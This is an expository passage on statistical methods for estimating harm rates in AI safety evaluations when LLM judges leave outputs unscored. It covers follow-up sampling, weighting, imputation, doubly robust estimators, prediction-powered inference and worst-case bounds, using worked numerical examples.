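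The last check in the appendix is an adversarial imputation. Temkit filled in every unparsed reply with the answer that would push the result furthest, first in one direction and then in the other, and recalculated the shift each time. The results ran from −0.32 to −0.025. The shift stays negative throughout, but even with only 7% of replies missing, its true size could be anything from almost zero to nearly double the published figure. The range is wide because the shift is only about five percentage points, which is less than the share of missing replies. Temkit considers both extremes implausible because every unparsed reply would have to push the result in the same direction, and that seems right.

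The appendix does not include a follow-up sample of the unparsed replies. Someone could have read 200 of them, chosen at random, and counted how many contained a usable verdict and how often each verdict appeared.

### Rerunning the failures

Rerunning only the parser on saved replies takes the least compute, because the judge isn't called again. Temkit had saved the raw replies and later ran a revised parser over all 75,898 collected by then. This cut the unparsed share from 8.32% to 7.85%. The measured shift changed from −0.14 to −0.17, mostly because the old parser had favoured "no". *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) adds a second step for multiple-choice answers. If a reply matches none of six text patterns, a language model reads it and decides whether it picks the correct option. The benchmark reports how many answers remain unscored beside each model's accuracy.

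After that, evaluators can resend the failed calls to the judge unchanged. Timeouts and rate limits should clear, while an output that fails repeatedly probably contains something the judge or its filter can't handle. At temperature 0, as with the dental judges, one retry is usually enough to tell these cases apart. Higher temperatures require several retries, because a judge may refuse the same text on some attempts and score it on others.

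This randomness makes the harm rate of the recovered outputs a poor guide to that of the rest. Suppose a judge refuses to score a mildly harmful response 30% of the time and a very harmful one 80% of the time. After a first refusal, the chance that three more attempts all fail is 0.3³, or about 3%, for the mild response and 0.8³, or about 51%, for the very harmful one. Reruns therefore recover nearly all the mild responses but only about half of the very harmful ones. Coverage improves, but the outputs that remain unscored are more harmful on average than the unscored outputs were before the reruns.

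Retries can also hide initial scoring failures. In *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), several language models score medical answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. If the parser can't find a score, the software asks the same model for a whole number from 0 to 10, and if that fails, for a rating of LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. Retries supplied 2.2% of the scores from 99,715 calls, and no call failed all three attempts. The software flags every score that came from a retry, which is good practice. The flags show that 1,284 of the 1,751 scores from the third prompt were on a single dataset, MedQA, which is worth investigating.

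But the third attempt turns LOW into a score of 0.1 and gives the same score to any answer it doesn't recognise, so a reply of "I can't assess this" would have been recorded as low harm. Coverage is perfect partly because unrecognised answers still receive a score. A fourth outcome, "unscored", would have been more informative.

### Why recorded data can't separate MAR from MNAR

Once the tests have ruled out MCAR, evaluators would like to know whether the gaps are MAR given the recorded features. If they were, the scored outputs in each category would be a fair sample of that category. The log can't settle this, and Model A's high-risk responses show why. The judge scored 102 of the 2,000 as harmful and 1,098 as safe, and left 800 unscored. Here are two accounts of how that could have happened:

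| | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, scored or not | 170 | 300 |
| Chance that the judge scores a harmful response | 60% | 34% |
| Chance that the judge scores a safe response | 60% | 64.6% |
| Scored as harmful | 102 | 102 |
| Scored as safe | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| Unscored | 800 | 800 |
| True harm rate | 8.5% | 15% |

The two accounts produce the same log. There are three unknowns (the harm rate and the two chances of being scored), but the log supplies only two independent numbers, the share scored as harmful and the share scored as safe. MAR makes the problem solvable by setting the two chances equal. Checking whether they are equal would require the labels of the 800 unscored responses, which the log doesn't contain. A larger evaluation would only estimate the same two numbers more precisely.

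Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved this in general. They take any fitted MNAR model, keep the part that describes the observed data, and replace its predictions for the missing values with those implied by MAR. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the original but makes different predictions about the missing values. Molenberghs and colleagues also point out that published tests of MAR against MNAR depend on the chosen MNAR model being true, which the data can't confirm.

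A second judge allows a partial test of MAR. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) shows that MAR can be tested when at least two variables have gaps, such as the labels from two judges. Suppose the first judge scored 1,200 of 2,000 high-risk responses, and a second judge scores all of those and 500 of the other 800. Under MAR, the second judge should find about the same harm rate in both groups. If it flags 8.5% of the 1,200 and 21% of the 500, the first judge's gaps are not MAR given prompt category.

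If it flags 8.5% of both, the result is consistent with MAR but doesn't confirm it, because the 300 responses that neither judge scored could still be much worse than the rest.

### The follow-up sample

Where MAR seems unjustified, *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* suggests following up a subsample of the nonrespondents. The idea comes from the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who proposed it in 1946 for postal surveys. Interviewing everyone who failed to return the form would be too expensive, so they suggested interviewing a random sample of those people and having each one represent several others. Statistical agencies still use this method. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, describe two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that restricted telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

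For a harm rate, evaluators draw a random sample of the unscored outputs and have them scored by other means, such as human reviewers or a different judge. Suppose reruns recovered none of Model A's 1,000 unscored responses. Reviewers read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find 20 harmful. Each reviewed response stands for ten unscored ones, so the estimate is

(180 + 1,000 × 20/100) / 10,000 = 380 / 10,000 = 3.8%

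The 180 are the harmful responses that the judge had already found. With m for the unscored share of all outputs, h for the harm rate in the follow-up sample and n for its size, the 95% margin is

1.96 × m × √(h(1 − h)/n) = 1.96 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.78 percentage points

so the range is about 3.0% to 4.6%. This covers only the uncertainty from the follow-up sampling, which is all there is if the rate is about these 10,000 responses and the verdicts are correct.

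The simple formula overstates the margin a little, since it ignores the fact that reviewers have read a sizeable part of a finite set. Multiplying by √(1 − n/1,000) corrects for this. If 20% of the sample is harmful at every size, the ranges are:

| Responses reviewed | Found harmful | 95% range | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.7% to 4.9% | 2.7% to 4.9% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.0% to 4.6% | 3.1% to 4.5% |
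| 200 | 40 | 3.2% to 4.4% | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| 400 | 80 | 3.4% to 4.2% | 3.5% to 4.1% |

By the simple formula, halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, but most of the benefit comes from the early reviews. Even 50 would be enough to show that the published 2.0% is too low. The margin is also proportional to m, so if only 1% of outputs were unscored, the same 100 reviews would give a margin of 0.08 points instead of 0.78.

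The formula fails when reviewers find few or no harmful responses. If they find none in 100, it gives a margin of error of zero, which is clearly too small. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at 3 divided by the sample size, here 3%. At most about 30 of the 1,000 would then be harmful, and the overall rate would lie between 1.8% and 2.1%.

The follow-up sample also gives grounds to reject MAR, which the log alone couldn't. If the judge's failures depended only on prompt category, about 68 of the 800 unscored high-risk responses (8.5%) and 2 of the 200 low-risk ones (1%) would be harmful. A random sample of 100 from these 1,000 would then contain about 7 harmful responses. The follow-up sample contained 20, which would be extremely unlikely by chance, so harmfulness, or something associated with it that the log doesn't record, must have affected which responses the judge scored.

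All of this requires a random draw from the full list of gaps, not the first 100 or the ones that look interesting. Drawing separately within groups guards against an unlucky mix. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), researchers audited responses that judges had already scored by drawing 185 of 6,830 at random, with five or six from each of 36 combinations of model and test configuration. Two people then labelled them without seeing the model, the configuration or the judges' verdicts. For Model A, drawing 80 high-risk and 20 low-risk responses would reduce the standard error only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39 points, but would guarantee the right balance in the sample.

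In the same audit, the two judges each missed one response that the final human labels counted as unsafe, and wrongly flagged six or seven safe ones. If people score the follow-up sample and a judge like these scored the rest, the combined rate mixes the judge's stricter standard with the reviewers' more lenient one. Evaluators can measure the difference by including some responses the judge did score in the reviewers' sample, without marking them.

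### When the second scorer fails too

Hansen and Hurwitz's method assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample responds, and *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) warns that this is hard to achieve. A missing score in the follow-up matters more than one in the original run because each sampled response represents several outputs. Suppose reviewers score only 90 of Model A's 100 sampled responses and find 18 harmful. Dropping the other ten leaves the rate at 20% and the estimate at 3.8%. The estimate would be 4.6% if all ten were harmful and 3.6% if none were, before any allowance for sampling error.

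The best protection is a second method that fails for different reasons. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) makes this point about medical records, where the first source might be whatever a clinic happened to enter and the second a phone call or a detailed chart review. The paper also requires that the follow-up not systematically leave out any group. In a safety evaluation, resending the refused responses to the same judge with a politer prompt is a weak follow-up. A judge from another provider is better because refusals vary so much between models. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a task, while another judge given identical prompts declined none. But two providers' filters could still block the same weapon instructions, in which case only people can score them.

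Annotators can find this material distressing and need to be free to refuse it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) warned its annotators about the content, told them to read only as far as each question required, and encouraged breaks. They could stop at any time or skip a row by leaving it blank and telling the researchers. *DANGERLENS* (2026) had annotators rate single words and word fragments for harm, and told them to enter "SKIP" and give a reason if an item was too distressing to judge.

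These rules are right, but the rows that reviewers skip are likely to be among the worst, so the new gaps are probably MNAR. Asking reviewers why they skipped a row helps separate distress from text they couldn't understand. A small follow-up sample also protects reviewers, because they read 100 of the responses that the judge refused to score instead of all 1,000. Evaluators can offer the skipped rows to a second reviewer who has agreed to read such material, and should report how many still have no verdict.

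## Weighting and imputation

Evaluators who lack the reviewer time for a follow-up sample can still use the log to improve on the complete-case rate if the annotations are missing at random (MAR). Under MAR, the scored outputs in each group represent the unscored outputs in the same group. Weighting counts each scored output more heavily in groups with poor coverage, while imputation fills in the missing verdicts. For Model A, both methods raise the estimate from 2.0% to 2.5%.

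### Inverse probability weighting

The judge scored 60% of Model A's high-risk responses, so each scored one stands for 1/0.6, or about 1.67 responses. Coverage of the low-risk responses was 97.5%, so each scored one stands for about 1.03. Dividing the harmful responses in each group by that group's coverage gives

78/0.975 + 102/0.6 = 80 + 170 = 250

which is 2.5% of 10,000. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952. The arithmetic is the same as for a deployment log sampled with known chances, except that nobody chose the 60%. Evaluators estimate it from the counts, and it is the right weight only if the judge was equally likely to score harmful and safe high-risk responses.

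In one part of its audit of a safety judge, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) weights the results to match a pool that was 94.5% refusals and 5.5% substantive answers. Such weighting can change the measured harm rate a lot. If annotators read equal numbers of each and found 10% of the substantive answers harmful but none of the refusals, the raw rate would be 5% and the weighted rate 0.55%.

The analysis also drops annotators' "cannot judge" answers. Weights based on the type of response can't correct for these omissions, because responses that are hard to judge probably differ from others of the same type. For seven items that one annotator couldn't judge, the final label comes from the other annotator, which is better than a statistical guess.

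### Filling in the missing verdicts

Regression imputation assigns each unscored output a harm rate predicted from its recorded features. The simplest version uses the harm rate in the output's group. For Model A, this adds 200 × 1% = 2 harmful low-risk responses and 800 × 8.5% = 68 harmful high-risk responses to the 180 already found. The total is 250, or 2.5% again.

Imputing a group's observed harm rate to its unscored outputs gives exactly the same estimate as weighting. Suppose a group has N outputs, n outputs were scored, and h of the scored outputs were harmful. Weighting divides h by the coverage, n/N. Imputation adds (N − n) × h/n to h. Both give N × h/n.

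A common mistake is to fill in the most likely label instead of the probability of harm. An unscored high-risk response has an 8.5% chance of being harmful, so its most likely label is "safe", as it is for every low-risk response. Filling in these labels counts all 1,000 unscored responses as safe, which is the same result as fail-open accounting. The harm rate falls to 180 out of 10,000, or 1.8%, which is further from 2.5% than the complete-case rate is.

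A better model doesn't solve this unless it gives some responses a more than 50% probability of being harmful, which is unusual when harm is rare. Analysts can easily impute the most likely class by mistake because the standard prediction function in many machine-learning libraries returns it. They have to request the probabilities and add those up to estimate the number of harmful responses.

### Multiple imputation

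Some analyses need a complete file of yes-or-no labels. Analysts can create one by drawing each missing label at random, so that about 8.5% of the unscored high-risk responses are labeled harmful. The resulting rate is right on average if MAR holds, but the confidence interval from a single file is too narrow because the usual formula treats the 1,000 imputed labels as observed.

Rubin, whose 1976 paper introduced the idea of MAR, developed multiple imputation to deal with this. It works as follows:

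1. Draw a plausible harm rate for each group. The high-risk rate of 8.5% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so one file might use 7.9% and the next 9.2%.
2. Draw a label for each unscored output at its group's rate.
3. Compute the overall harm rate and its variance from the completed file.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get M files.

Rubin's rules then combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the M estimates, and its variance is

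total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where W is the average of the M variances and B is the variance of the M estimates around their own average. W is the uncertainty that would remain with complete labels. B comes from the missing ones, and the 1/M allows for using a limited number of files.

Suppose five imputed files for Model A contain 237, 245, 251, 254 and 263 harmful responses. The average is 250, and the variance between files, B, is 95. If the 10,000 responses are a sample from everything the model might produce, the variance within each file, W, is about 10,000 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 244. The total variance is 244 + 1.2 × 95 = 358, so the standard error is about 19 responses, or 0.19 percentage points. The 95% range is 2.1% to 2.9%. A single file with 250 harmful responses would give a standard error of 0.16 points and a range of 2.2% to 2.8%.

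The difference is clearer if the rate describes only these 10,000 responses. W is then zero, so a single completed file implies no uncertainty, even though a tenth of the responses have no verdict. Multiple imputation gives a range of about 2.3% to 2.7%.

Analysts sometimes skip step 1 and use exactly 8.5% in every file. For Model A, this would lower B from an average of about 106 to about 64, because it ignores the uncertainty in the 8.5% estimate.

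### When the models use more features

So far the only feature has been prompt category. Suppose the log also records response length, and that the high-risk responses split like this (the totals are unchanged, but the split is invented):

| High-risk responses | Responses | Scored | Coverage | Harmful among scored | Complete-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 18 | 2% |
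| Long | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 84 | 28% |

Weighting by length as well as category gives 18/0.9 + 84/0.3 = 300 harmful high-risk responses instead of 170. With the 80 harmful low-risk responses, the overall rate is 3.8%. The estimate of 2.5% was too low because long responses were more often harmful and less likely to get a score.

Weighting and imputation still agree here because the analyst estimates coverage and harm rate separately for each combination of features. This becomes impractical as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, many with few or no scored outputs. Analysts therefore fit models, such as logistic regressions, that use data from other combinations to estimate the rate for each one. Weighting needs a model of coverage and imputation needs a model of harm, and the two models can be wrong in different ways. If an analyst includes length in the coverage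 model but not in the harm model, weighting gives a harm rate of 3.8% and imputation gives 2.5%.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examines a similar choice in credit scoring, where a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. The paper compares reweighting with extrapolation, which predicts the missing outcomes, and finds that extrapolation can produce models with smaller disparities between groups.

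A large gap between the weighted and imputed rates suggests that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because both models could omit the same feature.

### The doubly robust estimator

Analysts don't have to choose between the two models. The doubly robust estimator combines them:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ [ μ + R × (H − μ) / π ]

The sum runs over all N outputs. For each output, μ is the harm model's predicted chance that it is harmful, and π is the coverage model's predicted chance that it has a score. R is 1 if the output has a score, H is 1 if it is harmful, and each is 0 otherwise. The first term imputes a value for every output. The second weights up the harm model's errors on scored outputs to cover the unscored ones.

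Suppose the coverage model is correct, but the harm model leaves out length and predicts 8.5% for every high-risk response, for a total of 170. Among the 900 scored short responses, the harm model predicted 76.5 harmful and the judge labeled 18 harmful, an error of −58.5, which becomes −65 after dividing by 0.9. Among the 300 scored long responses, the model predicted 25.5 and the judge labeled 84, an error of +58.5, which becomes +195 after dividing by 0.3. The second term corrects the harm model's mistake, and the estimate is 170 − 65 + 195 = 300.

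Now suppose the harm model is right, but the coverage model ignores length and estimates 60% coverage for all high-risk responses. The predictions already add up to 300. The errors sum to zero among both the short and the long responses, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.

| Models that include length | Weighting | Imputation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
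| Coverage model only | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Harm model only | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The general reason appears in a proof by Zeng and colleagues. Under MAR, for outputs with the same features, the estimator's expected error is

(true harm rate − μ) × (true coverage − π) / π

The bias of a doubly robust estimate, which combines a harm model with a coverage model, is zero if either model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is smaller than either model's error because it depends on the product of the two. For example, if the harm model is off by 2 percentage points and the coverage model predicts 50% where the truth is 55%, the bias is 0.02 × 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.2 points.

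### Missing ratings from the same user

These formulas don't require the outputs to be independent, but the usual standard errors do. One user may ask a chatbot twenty related questions and rate a few of the answers. Zeng and colleagues studied the doubly robust estimator for such data, treating each user as a cluster and allowing ratings to depend on one another only within a cluster.

In the extreme case where all the observations in a cluster are identical, the effective sample size is the number of clusters. The same can happen in a safety evaluation that samples several responses to each prompt. If Model A's 10,000 responses were ten attempts at each of 1,000 prompts, and all ten attempts at any given prompt had the same outcome, the standard error would be about three times what the usual formula gives.

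Adding up each cluster's contributions before computing the variance avoids treating correlated errors as independent. Zeng and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets of 10,000 observations, with clusters of about 3 to 100. The cluster-based 95% intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time, while intervals that assumed independence contained it less often.

They also simulated what happens when the models are wrong. The true average was 5, and a wrong model used a straight line where the real relationship was curved. With 10,000 observations in clusters of 100, the mean squared errors were:

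| Models | Weighting | Imputation | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Only the coverage model right | 0.056 | 2.04 | 0.057 |
| Only the rating model right | 2.70 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Both wrong | 2.69 | 2.06 | 2.58 |

The protection worked almost perfectly in the middle rows. But when both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator did worse than plain imputation, and with only 1,000 observations the gap was much larger (5.40 against 1.96). A poor coverage model can give a few observations very large weights, which multiply the errors of a poor rating model. So the estimator is a good default only when at least one model is credible.

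To test the method on real text, the researchers used OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset with 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees. Each tree starts with one prompt and branches into alternative replies. The clusters in this test are trees rather than users. The messages have human ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers hid some of these ratings at random, with probabilities that depended on each message's content. Because they still had the hidden ratings, they could compare every estimate with the true average.

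Dropping the messages without ratings gave biased averages, and their intervals missed the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humour, the interval that assumed independence still missed the true average, but the cluster-based interval contained it.

In a second version, the chance of a missing rating depended on the conversation up to that message. The adjusted estimates were closer to the truth for three of the four ratings, including toxicity, and respecting the clusters made the intervals at least 10% wider. (This took about 20 hours of computing per rating, because the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to get the variance.)

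Ten per cent is a modest change, and ignoring clusters was a smaller problem here than ignoring the missing ratings. It would matter more with larger clusters or more similar outputs. The test also favours the estimator, because the researchers hid ratings according to features the estimator could use, which made MAR true by construction. The results are good evidence that the method works when MAR holds, but they don't show whether it holds when real users skip ratings or real judges decline outputs.

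### Prediction-powered inference

The methods above take every recorded verdict as correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for a judge that makes mistakes. A judge labels all the outputs, people label a random subset, and the human labels correct the judge's average:

estimated rate = judge's rate on the other outputs − average of (judge's label − human label) on the subset

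If people find 19 of the 500 outputs in the subset harmful and the judge flags 30, the judge overestimates the harm rate there by 11/500, or 2.2 percentage points. If it flags 6% of the outputs outside the subset, the corrected estimate is 6% − 2.2% = 3.8%.

This is closely related to the doubly robust estimator. The judge's label takes the place of the predicted harm, and π is the share of outputs that people label. Because the evaluators draw the outputs to be labeled, they know π exactly, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the human labels as missing completely at random (MCAR) by design.

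A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. A variant called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ and chooses λ to minimise the variance. Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Applying the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to a true harm rate of 3.8%, with 500 human labels and a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs among the other 9,500, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

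| Safe outputs the judge flags | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.40 | 0.77 |

With the more careful judge, PPI is as precise as nearly 1,200 human labels alone. With the judge that flags 10% of safe outputs, PPI is less precise than using the human labels alone, because false alarms greatly outnumber real harms. PPI++ avoids that loss by setting λ to about 0.25. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction for judge errors.

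PPI can also handle outputs the judge left unscored if people label a random sample of all outputs, including those without verdicts. Suppose evaluators enter "safe" for Model A's 1,000 missing verdicts, which makes the judge's harm rate 1.8%. If the true rate is 3.8%, a random sample of 500 responses contains about 19 harmful ones, and the judge's file marks 9 of them as harmful. The correction adds the other 10/500, or 2 percentage points, for a total of 3.8%.

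The placeholder does no harm here because people check it, but 450 of the 500 reviews are of responses that already have a verdict. If those verdicts are correct, the follow-up sample is far more efficient, because its 100 reviews give a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with about 0.6 from these 500. Evaluators who also doubt the judge's verdicts could sample both scored and unscored responses and give the unscored ones a higher chance of selection.

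Several studies from 2026 use PPI to evaluate language models or compare it with alternatives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a harm rate. Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers, using the safety dataset SafeRLHF, a few human labels and many labels from a Llama judge. Their method models the judge's error rates directly but keeps each one within a range that the human labels support. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method cut mean squared error by around 9% compared with existing methods, including PPI++. A version that also grouped the responses by the judge's confidence cut it by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

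*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of label to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. PPI was better than the paper's own test at recognising models that met the threshold. The researchers accept this disadvantage because their test also estimates the judge's error rates, which helps people choose a judge.

Outside safety, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies a form of PPI to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice only 68% of the time, so the researchers trained a classifier to find comparisons where the model and the human were likely to agree.

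PPI++ needs human labels for the model under evaluation, and borrowing them from another model is risky. Fiedler found one judge close to useless on one model's biology answers but about four times as informative on another's. In his simulations, PPI++'s 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time even with weak judges, whereas corrections that shared human labels between models could be badly wrong.

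PPI relies on the human-rated subset being random, a condition that is easily broken. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications assume evaluators select items without looking at earlier results. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that PPI intervals are invalid if the human ratings come from a biased sample, and develops a doubly robust estimator for that case. In a safety evaluation, the subset is no longer random if reviewers skip the responses they find most distressing.

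### Groups with no scored outputs

Every method that relies on the judge's own verdicts needs some scored outputs of each kind. Suppose 300 of Model A's high-risk responses concern biological weapons and the judge declined all of them. It scored 1,200 of the other 1,700 high-risk responses, including all 102 harmful ones. The coverage of the weapons group is zero, so weighting would have to divide zero by zero. What the software does instead amounts to an assumption about the 300 responses:

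| Treatment of the 300 responses | Estimated rate | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the group but still divide by 10,000 | 2.2% | None are harmful |
| Leave them out of the population too | 2.3% | They are as harmful as the average response |
| Merge them with the other high-risk responses | 2.5% | They are as harmful as other high-risk responses |

The last treatment is the most reasonable of the three, but it is still a guess, and probably too low if the judge declined to score the group because of its content. Using a regression model involves a similar guess that is harder to notice. The model predicts values for the weapons responses by extrapolating from other topics, and its output doesn't show that no scored weapons response supports the prediction.

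Very low coverage causes a milder version of the problem. If the judge had scored 5 of the 300, each scored response would represent 60, and a single harmful verdict would raise the overall rate by 0.6 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues warn that the doubly robust estimator also becomes unstable when a response has almost no chance of being scored. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

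Evaluators can avoid this problem by having people score some of the 300 responses. If that isn't possible, they can narrow the question. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Van Lancker, Tarima and colleagues, 2022) discusses trials in which lockdowns interrupted treatment and researchers wanted to know what would have happened without the interruptions. It recommends choosing a different target if plausible assumptions can't support a reliable estimate of the original one. For Model A, that would mean publishing a rate for the other 9,700 responses and stating that it doesn't cover biological weapons.

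### When harmfulness itself causes the gaps

Suppose the true rate is 3.8%, as the follow-up sample indicated, and the log records only prompt category. The judge then scored only 34% of the 300 harmful high-risk responses but about 65% of the safe ones. The log can't reveal this difference, so every method that uses only the log gives about 2.5%:

- Weighting counts each harmful high-risk response as 1.67 responses, because overall coverage is 60%. The correct weight is 1/0.34, or 2.94.
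- Imputation assigns a harm rate of 8.5% to the 800 unscored high-risk responses. In fact, 198 of them are harmful, or about 25%.
- Multiple imputation gives a range of 2.1% to 2.9%, which excludes the true rate. Drawing more files would not help, since the high-risk rates drawn for them would still centre on 8.5%.
- The doubly robust estimator has two models, but both rely on prompt category and both are wrong.

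The adjustment raises the estimate from 2.0% to 2.5%, which removes 0.5 points of the 1.8-point error. The methods' agreement isn't evidence that 2.5% is accurate, because they all rely on the same failed assumption. PPI avoids this error only if people label a random sample of all the responses. If they sample only from the scored responses, PPI gives 2.0%, or 2.5% after weighting by prompt category.

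In the earlier example, recording response length was enough to reach 3.8%, because length fully explained the judge's failures. Evaluators can look for similar features before a run. One promising candidate is the score of a small safety classifier that reads every response and can't decline. The score only has to separate milder responses from more dangerous ones, so that analysts compare each unscored response with scored responses of similar apparent risk. It doesn't have to be accurate enough to serve as a verdict. If the judge still declines the worst responses within each risk level, the estimate will remain too low, and analysts will have to make explicit assumptions about how far the unscored responses depart from MAR.

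## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Evaluators can bound the harm rate without knowing anything about the unscored responses. Of Model A's 10,000 responses, the judge found 180 harmful and left 1,000 unscored. The harm rate is therefore between 1.8%, if none of the unscored responses are harmful, and 11.8%, if all of them are. Evaluators can't tell from the log alone which rates in this range are more likely.

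Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such worst-case bounds from the same identity as the complete-case error in the first section. The identity contains one unknown, the harm rate among the unscored outputs. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

(1 − m) × scored rate ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − m) × scored rate + m

where m is the missing share. The distance between the two ends is m, so for Model A it is 10 percentage points. More outputs at the same coverage don't help. If Model A had given a million responses and the judge had left 100,000 unscored, with the same scored rate, the bounds would still be 1.8% and 11.8%.

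Splitting the responses by prompt category doesn't narrow the overall range either. The rate is between 1.0% and 3.5% for low-risk prompts and between 5.1% and 45.1% for high-risk prompts, and weighting these by each category's share of responses gives 1.8% to 11.8% again. Recorded features can narrow the range only with an assumption about how the unscored responses in each group compare with the scored ones.

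The bounds are wider for ratings with more levels. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that the bounds on an average score have width (M − 1) × m, where scores run from 1 to M and m is the fraction missing. With 10% of the scores missing, the bounds on an average from a five-point harm scale are 0.4 points apart.

### Adding sampling error

The range from 1.8% to 11.8% allows for missing verdicts. Unlike a confidence interval, which allows for sampling error, it doesn't shrink towards a point as the sample grows. If the harm rate describes only these 10,000 responses, the bounds are sufficient. If the responses are a sample of everything the model might produce, both bounds are estimates, with standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.32 percentage points.

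The usual way to combine the two is an interval that Imbens and Manski proposed in 2004. As *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains, it extends each end of the range by Z standard errors, where Z solves

Φ(Z + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−Z) = 0.95

and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Model A's bounds are about 31 standard errors apart, so the first term is practically 1 and Z is 1.645. The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 12.3%. Z is smaller than the familiar 1.96 because the true rate can't be near both ends at once, so only one of the two margins can fail. With 500 outputs, 10 known to be harmful and one unscored, the ends are so close together that Z rises to 1.83, and with no missing scores it is 1.96.

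The ordinary margin of error can be a small part of an opinion poll's total uncertainty. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the 2024 presidential race. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a sampling margin of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points.

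Their estimate is the midpoint of the bounds, and their "total margin of error" is

½ × √(coverage² / number scored + m²)

For Model A this gives 6.8% plus or minus 5.0 points, and sampling accounts for only about 0.02 points of that margin. The midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error, but using it amounts to assuming that half of the unscored responses are harmful. It is therefore a strange headline figure for a rare harm, and the two ends of the range are more informative.

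### A bracket from a judge with malformed replies

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, published a range of this kind for a judge whose replies often failed to parse. They tested whether judges of AI agents change their verdicts when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. Each judge assessed the same agent runs under a base policy and three rewordings that human annotators had certified as equivalent. The measured rate is the share of verdicts that changed under rewording, minus the share that changed when the judge got the same prompt again.

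One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, returned malformed replies on 153 of 735 pairs of verdicts. Weng and colleagues report that the verdict changed in 7.6% of the 582 usable pairs, or in 26.6% if every malformed reply is counted as a change. They state that the true rate lies between these two figures.

The upper figure is a true bound for the 735 pairs, but the lower one is a complete-case rate. It treats the 153 failed pairs as if their verdicts would have changed as often as the others. If none of them had changed, the rate would be 7.6% × 582/735, or about 6%. The paper's own proof contains this rescaling, although the published bracket leaves it out. A quick check would have caught the problem: the width should equal the missing share, which is 153/735, or 21 points, and the published bracket is only 19 points wide. (Temkit's adversarial imputation in *AMEL* avoided this mistake by pushing the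 missing replies to both extremes.)

The bracket also leaves out 55 of the 300 agent runs that Gemini judged. The researchers dropped them because Gemini's verdicts under the base policy were unreadable. Those runs would have added 165 pairs. If their verdicts could also have gone either way, the range for all 300 runs is roughly 5% to 40%.

Correcting the lower end makes little difference to the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Weng and colleagues combine the rate with two other measures in a reliability score, which is between 0.03 and 0.41 for Gemini and 0.47 for Haiku. With a lower end of 6%, Gemini's best possible score rises to about 0.44, still below Haiku's. But Weng and colleagues are wrong to say, at one point in the appendix, that Gemini is the least reliable judge across the whole bracket, because DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 0.28 falls inside Gemini's range.

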